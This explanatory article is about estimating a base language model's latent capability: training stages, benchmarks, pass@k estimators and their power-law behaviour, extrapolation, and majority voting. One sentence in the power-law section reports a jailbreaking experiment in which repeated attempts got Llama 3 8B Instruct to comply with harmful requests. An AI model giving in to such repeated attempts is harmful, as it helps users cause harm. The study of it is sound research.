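# Estimating what a base language model can do before reinforcement learning

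## Base models, reinforcement learning and the test sets

A base language model is a neural network trained to predict text but not yet trained to follow instructions or solve problems. It may write a correct solution to a mathematics competition question on one attempt and go off topic on the next, so a single attempt tends to understate what it can do. To estimate its ability more fully, researchers sample many answers and count the correct ones, take the most frequent answer, change the prompt, or train the model further and measure it again. Developers need these estimates to decide which base model to put through expensive reinforcement learning. Researchers also use them to debate whether that training creates ability or uncovers ability that was already there.

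### How developers make a base model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The Allen Institute for AI has published the full training recipe for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, code and academic PDFs.

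In the next stage, mid-training, the network still learns to predict the next token, but the developers choose the text to teach particular skills. For Olmo 3, this stage covered 100 billion tokens. About a fifth of them were synthetic mathematics, another fifth were code, about 8% were "thinking traces" (step-by-step reasoning written by other models), and about 6% were instructions with their answers. A last stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens trains the network to handle long documents. A base model is the network after all these stages, before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

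### What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the network on example answers. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes how it differs from pretraining. Each example pairs an instruction with a target response, special markers separate the two, and only the response tokens count towards the training loss. Because a successful answer always follows the marker for the assistant's turn, that marker becomes a cue for answering successfully. When a stronger model writes the example answers, the procedure is called distillation.

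Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems with checkable answers but doesn't need example solutions. The model generates several responses to each problem, and an automatic verifier gives each response a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training step makes the correct responses more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, and the updated model generates the next batch. GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, measures each reward relative to the average for all responses to the same problem, so a problem on which every response fails provides no learning signal in that round. Some developers apply RLVR directly to a base model ("zero" training), while others apply it after SFT. In either case, the model a run begins from is called its starting model.

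### Why a base model rambles

Chan and colleagues attribute much of a base model's odd behaviour to its objective, which favours plausible text over correct text. A base model may continue a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and then an explanation of why it is wrong, because good textbooks contain such deliberate mistakes. The researchers conclude that nobody can assume a base model's output is a real attempt at the answer. They also show that simple linguistic patterns can yield valid conclusions by coincidence, so a high score may overstate ability. But their argument is a stronger reason to doubt that a low score means low ability, because a page of derivation that ends in the right three-digit number is harder to attribute to coincidence than the correct last word of a syllogism.

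Another difficulty is that base models often keep writing after they have answered the question, much as an exam paper continues after one answer. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) reports that Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, frequently completed a solution and then started a new user turn, which broke the grader and made the score collapse. After reinforcement learning, Qwen gave one response with one final answer.

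The wording around a question can lower a score just as much. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 0.0% over five mathematics test sets when each problem was wrapped in the prompt template associated with DeepSeek's R1 model, and that it did best with no template. The researchers suspect that its pretraining text included questions joined directly to their answers. Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar effect while building Olmo 3. Adding chat data with special markers to a mid-training trial cut the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 49.43% to 0, and they attributed the drop mainly to answers that the grader could no longer parse. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02%. An evaluator who saw only the zero would have badly underestimated the model's arithmetic, and later training that fixed the format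 would have looked like a large improvement in reasoning.

### Sampling, chain of thought and the verifier

A language model produces a response by sampling, which means it draws one token from its probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Two settings control the draw, temperature and top-p. Temperature, T, changes the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.6 moves them to about 0.91 and 0.09, while a temperature above 1 brings them closer together. In the limit of zero temperature, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Top-p excludes the least likely tokens, so at a top-p of 0.95 the model draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

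Sampling settings matter a good deal when the aim is to find rare correct answers, because a low temperature produces near-copies of the same attempt and a high one produces nonsense. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at the centre of the dispute, used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The prompts for the base models contained no worked examples, to avoid influencing their reasoning. The base models often returned unformatted or nonsensical text, but with enough samples they also produced well-formed, correct solutions to hard problems.

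On such problems the response usually contains a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning written out before the final answer. Every token written becomes input for the next, so a model can build on partial results instead of producing the answer in one step. This makes responses longer. Evaluators set a token limit on each response (16,384 tokens in most of the runs by Yue and colleagues) and normally mark a response wrong if the limit cuts it off. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lets responses run up to the model's full context length and still grades as incorrect any that reach it.

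The verifier then checks the result. In UK Government BEIS's *AIME 2026*, an open implementation of one mathematics test, the scorer strips the "boxed" formatting from the final answer and compares the number with the key. For code, the verifier runs the program against unit tests. Neither method checks the reasoning, so a wrong argument that reaches the right number passes.

### The test sets

MATH-500 contains 500 problems from the test set of MATH, a 2021 collection of school-competition questions in algebra, geometry, number theory and related subjects. The answers may be numbers or algebraic expressions, so the verifier has to recognise equivalent forms.

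The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour, 15-question exam for strong high-school students, whose median score has historically been four to six correct answers. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. The two versions given each year contain 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The evaluation company Vals AI averages eight runs per model on its *AIME* leaderboard to reduce random variation in the scores.

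HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 short Python functions. The model is given a function's name and description and writes the body, which unit tests then check. HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same problems. LiveCodeBench collects harder problems from programming contests and records when each appeared, so evaluators can choose problems newer than a model's training data. Yue and colleagues used the 279 problems in its fifth version, which date from August 2024 to January 2025.

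Each SWE-bench task comes from a real issue that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue text and the code base, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then check the edit. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and must now pass, while others passed both before and after it and must still pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three people labelling each. Based on the labels, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of these tasks for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults, and drew the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the remainder. A SWE-bench score also depends on the harness, the program through which the model searches files and runs commands. A base model that cannot keep to a format will struggle to use one.

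The best models now score near the maximum on both AIME and SWE-bench Verified. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers together, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Vals AI table with 98.13% in April 2026, and Vals AI has since retired the test. For the 2026 papers, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% and GPT-5.4 at 99.17%. Those figures come from MathArena, whose own paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), describes the easier final-answer competitions as saturated. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o scored 33.2% in August 2024. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* table of September 1, 2026 lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all with a harness that offers only a command line. Vals AI has retired this test too. OpenAI had already stopped reporting it by February 2026, citing flawed tests and contamination in *Why SWE-bench Verified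 no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Developers now use harder tests, such as the research-level problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, on which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98%.

The older test sets remain useful for the smaller open models used in most research on latent capability. Ettinger and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 32B scores 15.7% on AIME 2024, while Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model of the same size with extensive reasoning training, scores 80.6%. This gap is large enough for researchers to study what caused it.

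### Four meanings of latent capability

Writers use "latent capability" to mean at least four things: what a model can ever produce, what it mostly produces, what it produces under the best prompt, or what training can bring out. Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes between producing an answer at all and producing it reliably when it discusses GPT-5's 69% on a group of harder AIME problems. GPT-5 had solved each problem at least once in four tries, so Epoch AI attributed the missing 31% to unreliability rather than a lack of capability. The group contained only four problems, but the distinction applies to groups of any size.

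An invented example shows how much the meanings can differ. Suppose that a base model gets an AIME problem whose answer is 204, and an evaluator draws 100 samples. Two end in 204, 31 end in 210 because of an easy mistake, and 27 end in various other integers. The remaining 40 move on to a new question without stating an answer. The evaluator then adds two worked examples before the problem and draws 100 more samples. This time, 24 end in 204 and 38 in 210. Finally, a developer trains the model with RLVR on other problems, after which 85 of 100 samples end in 204.

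| Meaning | Result on the invented problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can ever produce | 2 correct samples in 100 | Solves it |
| What it mostly produces | 210 is the most frequent answer | Fails |
| What it produces under the best prompt | 24 correct samples in 100 | Solves it about one time in four |
| What training can bring out | 85 correct samples in 100 | Solves it dependably |

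Each verdict depends on the evaluator's choices. If the true success rate is 2%, an evaluator who stops at ten samples has an 82% chance of seeing no correct answer and might record the problem as beyond the model. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, makes this dependence on the number of attempts explicit. The "best prompt" is likewise only the best one tried so far. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses "underelicitation" for scores that fall below a model's true performance because of settings and other implementation details, and recommends an almost adversarial search for such errors.

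What training can bring out is the least settled of the four, because it depends on the training. If the developer had included this problem and drawn eight responses to it at each visit, as Yue and colleagues did in their controlled runs, all eight would have failed 85% of the time at the outset, leaving GRPO nothing to reinforce. With 32 responses, the figure falls to 52%. The outcome also depends on chance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B with random rewards on random tokens set in a mathematics template. The model averaged 44.3% before training. Eight runs that differed only in their random seed ended anywhere from 0 to 91.5%, and four of them gained more than ten points. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so the gains must have come from something the model already had, whether skill or a habit of format. A developer who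 had made only the run that ended at 0% would have concluded that the model had nothing for training to bring out.

### What the comparisons start from

The most common evidence compares a model's scores before and after RLVR, but the "before" model is often not a base model. Yue and colleagues started from base models in their main mathematics experiments. For code, they compared RLVR-trained models with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which is instruction-tuned, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was trained on a stronger model's reasoning. They followed the convention in open-source work, where zero training (applying RL directly to a base model) had proved unstable and not very effective for code. These comparisons isolate the effect of RLVR well enough, but they don't directly measure what the model could do after pretraining alone, because SFT or distillation had already changed it.

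True base models have also moved closer to trained ones. Some of the thinking traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data came from o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning, so Olmo 3 learned from the results of another model's reinforcement learning before its own began. In a trial that held the total amount of data constant, training on a mix with thinking traces and instruction data gave a score of 48.7 on the developers' group of mathematics tests, compared with 43.1 for a mix without them. A member of the Olmo team writes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that the team also regularly ran reinforcement learning on candidate base models for feedback while it was still adjusting the mid-training data. The finished base model was therefore partly selected for responding well to reinforcement learning, and its latent capability can't be read as what ordinary text alone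 would have produced.

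## Pass@k, which counts any correct sample

Pass@k gives a model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct. Researchers who use it to estimate latent capability reason that a model rarely produces a correct solution to a hard problem without some ability to solve it, so one success among many failures is evidence of that ability. The number of attempts must be limited because, as Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys*, a model that assigns some probability to every possible text would solve every problem if it could sample forever. These researchers' claim is therefore that a model has an ability if a correct solution appears within a feasible number of attempts. What is feasible depends on cost and purpose. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, and they note that AlphaCode, an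 earlier system for competitive programming, kept improving up to a million.

### Origins in program synthesis

The measure comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) translated pseudocode into C++ line by line. A model proposed up to 100 translations of each line, and a search procedure combined them into whole programs, starting with the most probable combination. Each trial allowed one compilation and one run on public tests, and the program finally submitted also had to pass hidden tests. The paper reported the share of programs the system got right within a given number of trials. The best search method reached 44.7% with 100 trials, compared with 25.6% for the most probable translation alone. The trials were not independent samples, because the search tried combinations in order and used compiler errors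 to decide what to try next.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied the idea to independent samples from a language model. They trained GPT models on 159 GB of Python code from GitHub, called the result Codex, and wrote HumanEval to test it. Codex had only learned to predict text, so it was a base model specialised in code. The largest version solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

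The paper gives single-sample success rates for three of the problems, which can be used to calculate how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts.

| Success rate of one sample | Chance of success in 10 samples | Chance of success in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Extra attempts add almost nothing to the chance of solving the first problem but raise it a great deal for the other two. Pass@100 gives the first two problems equal credit, although a programmer who sampled only once would usually get a wrong program for the second.

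### Estimating pass@k from a batch of samples

If one sample solves a problem with probability p, k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The score for a test set is the average over its problems. Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from samples. The simplest way is to draw exactly k samples and record whether any is correct. This gives the right answer on average, but each problem contributes only a yes or a no, so the score can change a lot from one run to the next.

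Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger batch of n samples and count the number that are correct, c. They then work out what fraction of all the possible groups of k samples from this batch would contain at least one correct sample. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(n, k) groups in total, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only incorrect samples. The estimate is therefore

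pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Any group of k samples, chosen without looking at which ones are correct, fails with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over all such groups doesn't change that expected value. The algebra gives the same result. A batch contains exactly i correct samples with probability C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i), and the product C(n − i, k) C(n, i) / C(n, k) simplifies to C(n − k, i). The expected value of the failure term is then

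Σ C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = (1 − p)^k × Σ C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−k−i) = (1 − p)^k

where i runs from 0 to n − k. The last sum adds up all the probabilities for the number of correct samples in a batch of n − k, so it equals 1.

Putting the observed success rate directly into the formula, as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives a result that is too low on average. This is equivalent to drawing k samples from the batch with replacement, so the same failure can come up twice. The function (1 − x)^k is convex, so it rises more when the observed rate is too low than it falls when the rate is too high by the same amount. Errors in c/n therefore raise the estimated failure rate on average.

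The invented AIME problem in the previous section had 2 correct samples in 100. For k = 10, the failure term C(98, 10) / C(100, 10) reduces to (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or 0.809, so the unbiased estimate of pass@10 is 0.191. The shortcut gives 1 − 0.98^10, or 0.183. This matches the true pass@10 of a model with a 2% success rate only because the batch had exactly 2 correct samples, and that number varies from batch to batch. Averaged over many batches of 100 from such a model, the shortcut gives about 0.176, while the unbiased estimator gives 0.183.

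Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut was still slightly biased even when n was more than five times k. The bias shrinks as n grows, so a model can appear to improve only because the evaluator drew more samples. This makes scores hard to compare across studies that used different values of n.

The binomial coefficients in the unbiased formula become enormous (C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58), and computing them directly can cause numerical errors. The code that Chen and colleagues published uses an equivalent product:

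pass@k ≈ 1 − (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n)

The product has one factor for each correct sample. The example has two correct samples, so the product is (1 − 10/99) × (1 − 10/100), which again comes to 0.809. If the batch contains fewer than k incorrect samples, every group of k must include a correct one, so the code returns 1.

### How many samples, and at what temperature

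The estimator requires n to be at least k, because a group of k can't be drawn from fewer than k samples. When n equals k, there is only one possible group, so the estimate for each problem is again either 0 or 1. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) derives the estimate's variance as p(1 − p)/n for pass@1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) for pass@n. For one problem with a success rate p of 2% and n = 100 samples, these formulas give standard deviations of 1.4 and 34 percentage points, respectively.

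*Don't Pass@k* (2025) objects that such noise makes rankings of models unstable when k is close to n. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) concludes that an n of two to four times k is stable enough. Reinforcement learning studies don't always use that many samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) compares a base model with its trained version at values of k up to 256, using 256 samples per problem. Averaging over a large test set reduces the noise, but AIME has only 30 problems a year. A comparison of two models also needs a confidence band for the difference between them.

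A model may be able to solve a problem even if a batch contains no correct sample. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), researchers selected problems that a model had failed to solve in 128 samples. With 128 new samples for each, the same model solved about 19% of these problems.

The best sampling temperature also changes with k. Chen and colleagues found that a 679-million-parameter Codex did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. At large k, the greater variety at a high temperature outweighs the extra errors, because pass@k needs only one sample to be right. Measuring the whole curve at one temperature, as Yue and colleagues did at 0.6, may therefore understate what the model can do at some values of k. Top-p also matters, because it may exclude a token that a correct solution needs, and then no number of samples will produce that solution.

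### Large Language Monkeys

Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, which is the same as pass@k. Several of the models they tested were base models. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On 128 problems from MATH, Pythia-160M's coverage rose from 0.27% to 57%.

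The Pythia result shows why the feasibility condition matters. The model has only 160 million parameters, and few people would conclude from a success rate of about one in 400 that it understands competition mathematics. Some of its correct answers may come from wrong reasoning. On CodeContests, where a correct answer has to be a working program, every Pythia model scored zero even with 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. Repeated sampling produced many correct answers on one test set and none on the other, which is some evidence that its success depends on what the model has learned and not only on the number of attempts.

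The best-known result in "Large Language Monkeys" comes from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench in which each fix involves a single file. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Each of its attempts was a complete run in the Moatless Tools harness. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct was instruction-tuned, so the result is weak evidence of what a base model could do with the same harness.

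Two details of the experiment affect how reliable the 56% is. Brown and colleagues chose the unusually high temperature of 1.6 after trying four settings on 50 problems from the test set, which may have raised the result slightly. They also found that 11.3% of the issues had flaky tests, which can pass the same code on one run and fail it on the next, so a model with 250 attempts has many chances to pass by luck. To reduce this risk, they ran the tests for those issues 11 times and took the majority result. They saw a similar trend when they removed those issues.

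The costs suggest that at least small sampling budgets were already practical. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o in the same harness solved 24.00% for $39.

Brown and colleagues also found that the logarithm of coverage often followed a power law in the number of samples k, log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b, where a and b depend on the model and the test set. The fit was loose for some combinations of model and test set, most visibly on a set of formal proofs. Within a model family, the coverage curves had similar shapes but started at different points, so moving from one level of coverage to another took roughly the same multiple of the sampling budget for each model.

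### Why average failure follows a power law

These smooth curves are puzzling at first, because the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. If each attempt has a 0.5 chance of success, ten attempts all fail about once in a thousand times, and 100 attempts practically never all fail. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on the Pythia models and found that it held for every problem, but that the failure rate averaged over problems fell much more slowly, as a power of k.

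Their explanation is that problems differ in difficulty and a few are extremely hard. After k attempts, a model has probably solved most problems with a success rate well above 1/k. The remaining failures come mostly from problems with success rates below about 1/k, so the average failure rate depends on how many of these there are. If success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^k over p, which equals 1/(k + 1). That is about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. The average therefore falls roughly as a power law with exponent −1, even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially.

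The general case needs only one more step, which *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out briefly. Suppose that the density of success rates near zero behaves like C·p^(b−1), for some constants C and b. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), and substituting z = pk gives

average failure ≈ ∫ e^(−pk) C p^(b−1) dp = C k^(−b) ∫ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, so that Γ(b) is just a number. A small b means that many problems are very hard and the failure rate falls slowly. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many samples only halve it.

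Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the connection also holds in reverse, under mild conditions: a power law in k implies this kind of concentration of success rates near zero. The connection also explains why, in an experiment on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests), repeated attempts on Llama 3 8B Instruct succeeded faster than any power law. Every prompt had worked within the sampling budget, so no group of extremely hard prompts slowed the average down.

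A pass@k curve need not level off at a natural limit of the model's latent capability. When the power law holds, each tenfold increase in k lets the model solve more of the harder problems, so a statement such as "the model can solve 80% of these problems" is incomplete without the value of k. At large k, the curve also depends on very few problems, and in a test set of 128, each one changes the score by 0.8 percentage points.

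### Extrapolating to budgets nobody has sampled

Drawing 10,000 samples for every problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict pass@k for large k from small batches. A common method fits a straight line to the measured scores on logarithmic scales and extends it. Kazdan and colleagues identify several faults in this method. The same samples produce every point on the curve, so the errors are not independent, and they are larger at some values of k than at others. The curve may also not yet follow its power law at the values of k used for the fit. If the failure rate is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly, a line fitted at small k will follow the large term, even though the small one determines the failure rate at large k. In their tests, this method often predicted success rates above 100%.

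Their alternative models the success rates of the individual problems. It assumes that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If a problem's success rate comes from this distribution, the probability of s correct answers in n samples is

C(n, s) × Be(s + α, n − s + β) / Be(α, β)

where Be is the beta function. This is the Beta-Binomial distribution. The researchers choose the α and β that make the observed counts for all problems most probable, and then predict

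pass@k ≈ 1 − Be(α, β + k) / Be(α, β)

When α and β are both 1, success rates are spread evenly and the formula gives 1 − 1/(k + 1), as in the earlier example. In general, α corresponds to the exponent b.

Kazdan and colleagues also give each new sample to the problem with the fewest successes so far, or, in a tie, to the one with the fewest attempts. This makes sense because whether an easy problem has a success rate of 25% or 75% hardly affects a forecast for k = 1,000. They tested the whole method on sets of 100 to 200 problems with 10,000 recorded samples each, and it came closest to the true curves across models and datasets. An earlier method used by Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts success rates into bins, consistently predicted too little success at large k.

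Problems with no observed successes limit all such methods. A problem with 0 correct samples in 100 might have a success rate of 1%, one in a million, or exactly zero. Even at 1%, all 100 samples fail about 37% of the time. But pass@10,000 would be almost 100% in the first case, about 1% in the second, and zero in the third. A Beta distribution gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero, so the fitted curve approaches 100% as k grows. The method therefore assumes that the model can solve every problem with enough attempts, which is close to what researchers of latent capability want to find out.

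Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that success counts from n samples per problem do not, in general, determine average pass@k for any k greater than n, even with an unlimited number of problems. Adding problems only makes the estimates for k up to n more precise. One of their bounds shows how wide the range of possibilities can be. Suppose a model produces no correct answer in 100 samples on 30% of the problems in a test set, and nothing else is known. The failure rate after 1,000 samples could still be 30%, if the model can never solve those problems, or it could be as low as 0.3^10, about 0.0006%, if all the problems are equally hard.

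The full set of counts narrows this range, but often not by much. Singh and Singh took the 10,000-sample data from Brown and colleagues and asked what an evaluator with 16 samples per problem could infer about pass@k at k = 1,000. The highest failure rate consistent with the counts was from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and test set. Even with 10,000 samples per problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had no correct sample for 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems.

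They also compared Beta-Binomial forecasts with the recorded results, after smoothing the observed frequencies slightly so that none was zero. In three of the four cases, the forecast failure rate was somewhat too high. In the fourth, on GSM8K, it was too low by a factor of at least 85. Almost all of the remaining failures there came from a single problem with 13 correct answers in 10,000. Every other problem had a success rate above 20%, so this one was an outlier that no smooth Beta curve can represent well.

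Shorter extrapolations have been more reliable. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits a mixture of up to four Beta distributions and adds confidence intervals. With five samples on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the 95% intervals for results at k = 60 contained the reference value from 80 samples for all 20 models. But the intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide, too wide to separate most pairs of models. The paper recommends the direct estimator for scores whenever n is at least k, and the fitted model for larger values of k and for confidence intervals. Going from 5 samples to 60 is also a much smaller step than going from 16 to 1,000. A forecast for k far beyond the number of samples drawn mostly reflects the distribution the researchers assumed.

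### What an oracle verifier hides

Pass@k assumes that something can pick out the correct sample. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an oracle that knows the unit tests and chooses the best of k samples. Users usually have no such oracle. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct standalone functions, produced at least one working program for 77.5% of HumanEval problems within 100 samples. When the researchers chose one of those samples per problem without using the tests, by taking the one with the highest average log-probability per token, they solved 44.5%. Generating only one sample per problem solved 37.7%. A user who had only the model's own probabilities to go by would therefore have missed most of the gain from extra sampling.

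A user with even a few tests can do much better. Chen and colleagues tried Codex on APPS, a set of coding problems with three worked input-output examples each. They drew 1,000 samples per problem and kept only the programs that passed all three examples. On introductory problems, a single program from this filtered set was correct 22.78% of the time, compared with 4.14% without the filter and a pass@1000 of 25.02%. On competition problems, the filter raised the score from 0.02% to 3.04%, compared with a pass@1000 of 3.23%. So when any of the 1,000 samples was correct, a user could usually have found a correct program by running the three examples.

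The oracle can also reject correct solutions, so a model could solve a problem and get no credit. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, some of these solutions failed, often because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs.

In reinforcement learning, the trainer has a verifier, so a rare correct sample is useful even if no user could have recognised it. Kazdan and colleagues mention choosing batches large enough to contain at least one success on hard training problems as one use for their forecasts. Pass@k suits this purpose because, when k is the batch size, it gives the expected share of problems with at least one correct response to reinforce.

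Mathematics is the hardest case for users because they have no tests to run on a numerical answer. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose one answer per problem without the answer key, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model, a second network that scores solutions. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because the additional correct answers were too rare among the samples for the methods to pick them out.

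## Majority voting, which counts the most frequent answer

Under majority voting, a model can solve a problem if it gives the correct answer more often than any other. This is stricter than pass@k, which gives credit for a correct answer even if nobody could have picked it out without the answer key. Two correct samples in 100 count for little if 31 others agree on the same wrong answer, because a user would have good reason to believe the 31. The measure is maj@k, the probability that the most frequent answer among k samples is correct, averaged over problems. Some papers call it cons@k, short for consensus. The winning answer needs more votes than any other answer, but not necessarily more than half.

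### Self-consistency, from arithmetic to Minerva

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several ways to reach its one correct answer, while faulty reasoning tends to lead to different answers. They put worked examples with written-out reasoning before the question, sampled many responses instead of a single greedy one, extracted the final answer from each (in arithmetic, the first number after "The answer is") and chose the most common. Two responses that reach the same number by different methods count as two votes for it.

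Wang and colleagues tested majority voting on models with no extra training for it. With eight worked examples and 40 samples per problem, voting raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model trained to predict text, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. The researchers also weighted each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the response, adjusted for length. PaLM-540B then scored 74.1%, no better than with a plain count, because it had assigned nearly the same probability to all its solutions, right or wrong. Agreement between samples was therefore more informative than the probability of any one sample. Counting votes needs no answer key, so researchers can also use it to choose an opening phrase for a base model's responses.

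*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) applied majority voting to Minerva, which Google made by training PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Minerva had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so it resembles a present-day base model after mid-training. On MATH, voting raised the 62-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 27.6% to 43.4% with 256 samples per problem, and the 540-billion-parameter version's from 33.6% to 50.3% with 64 samples.

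### Counting the votes

Equivalent answers can split a vote. If 20% of samples end in 1/√3 and 15% in √3/3, a wrong answer with 25% wins unless the evaluator recognises that the first two are equal. In the Minerva experiments, each worked example used the same wording to state its final answer, so that a program could find the answer in the model's response. The program then removed units, currency signs and thousands separators. To test whether two expressions were equal, it used an algebra package to subtract one from the other and check whether the result simplified to zero.

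Some samples contain no answer, and these are usually left out of the vote. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found no answer in 12.2% of the responses that the small base model Qwen3-4B-Base gave to AIME problems. In the invented AIME problem from the first section, 40 of the 100 samples stated no answer, so counting "no answer" as a candidate would have made it the winner, ahead of the answer 210, which got 31 votes. The model fails that problem under either rule, but the choice would matter if 210 had been correct.

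Ties matter most when k is small. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time and an evaluator draws two samples. The two samples often disagree, so the score depends largely on the tie rule: maj@2 is 9% if a tie counts as a failure, 51% if it counts as a success, and 30% if the evaluator picks one of the tied answers at random. Random choice is the fairest of these rules, and it makes maj@2 equal to the accuracy of a single sample.

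### What the vote converges to

As k grows, maj@k approaches the share of problems for which the model's single most likely answer is correct. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves this by comparing the most likely answer with each of the others. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all chains of thought that end in it. Greedy decoding follows only one chain, so it may miss the most likely answer, whose probability can be spread across many individually improbable chains.

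Let the most likely answer have probability p and a rival have probability q. Each new sample raises the leader's margin over this rival by one with probability p, lowers it by one with probability q, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For any t greater than 1, the chance that the margin is zero or negative after k samples is at most the expected value of t^(−margin), which is

(1 − p − q + p/t + qt)^k

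The choice t = √(p/q) makes this as small as possible and gives the bound that appears in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025):

chance that the rival catches up ≤ (1 − (√p − √q)²)^k ≤ e^(−k(√p − √q)²)

The bound shrinks to zero whenever p is greater than q. Adding up the bounds for all the rival answers shows that the vote converges to the most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

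On each of two invented problems, 30% of a model's samples are correct. On the first, the wrong samples all give different answers, so majority voting over many samples picks the correct answer. On the second, 45% of samples give the same wrong answer and the remaining 25% are scattered, so majority voting picks that wrong answer.

| Measure | Scattered errors | One wrong answer at 45% |
|---|---|---|
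| Pass@10 | 97% | 97% |
| Maj@10 | 86% | 29% |
| Maj@100 | over 99.9% | 4% |
| Maj@k as k grows without limit | 100% | 0% |

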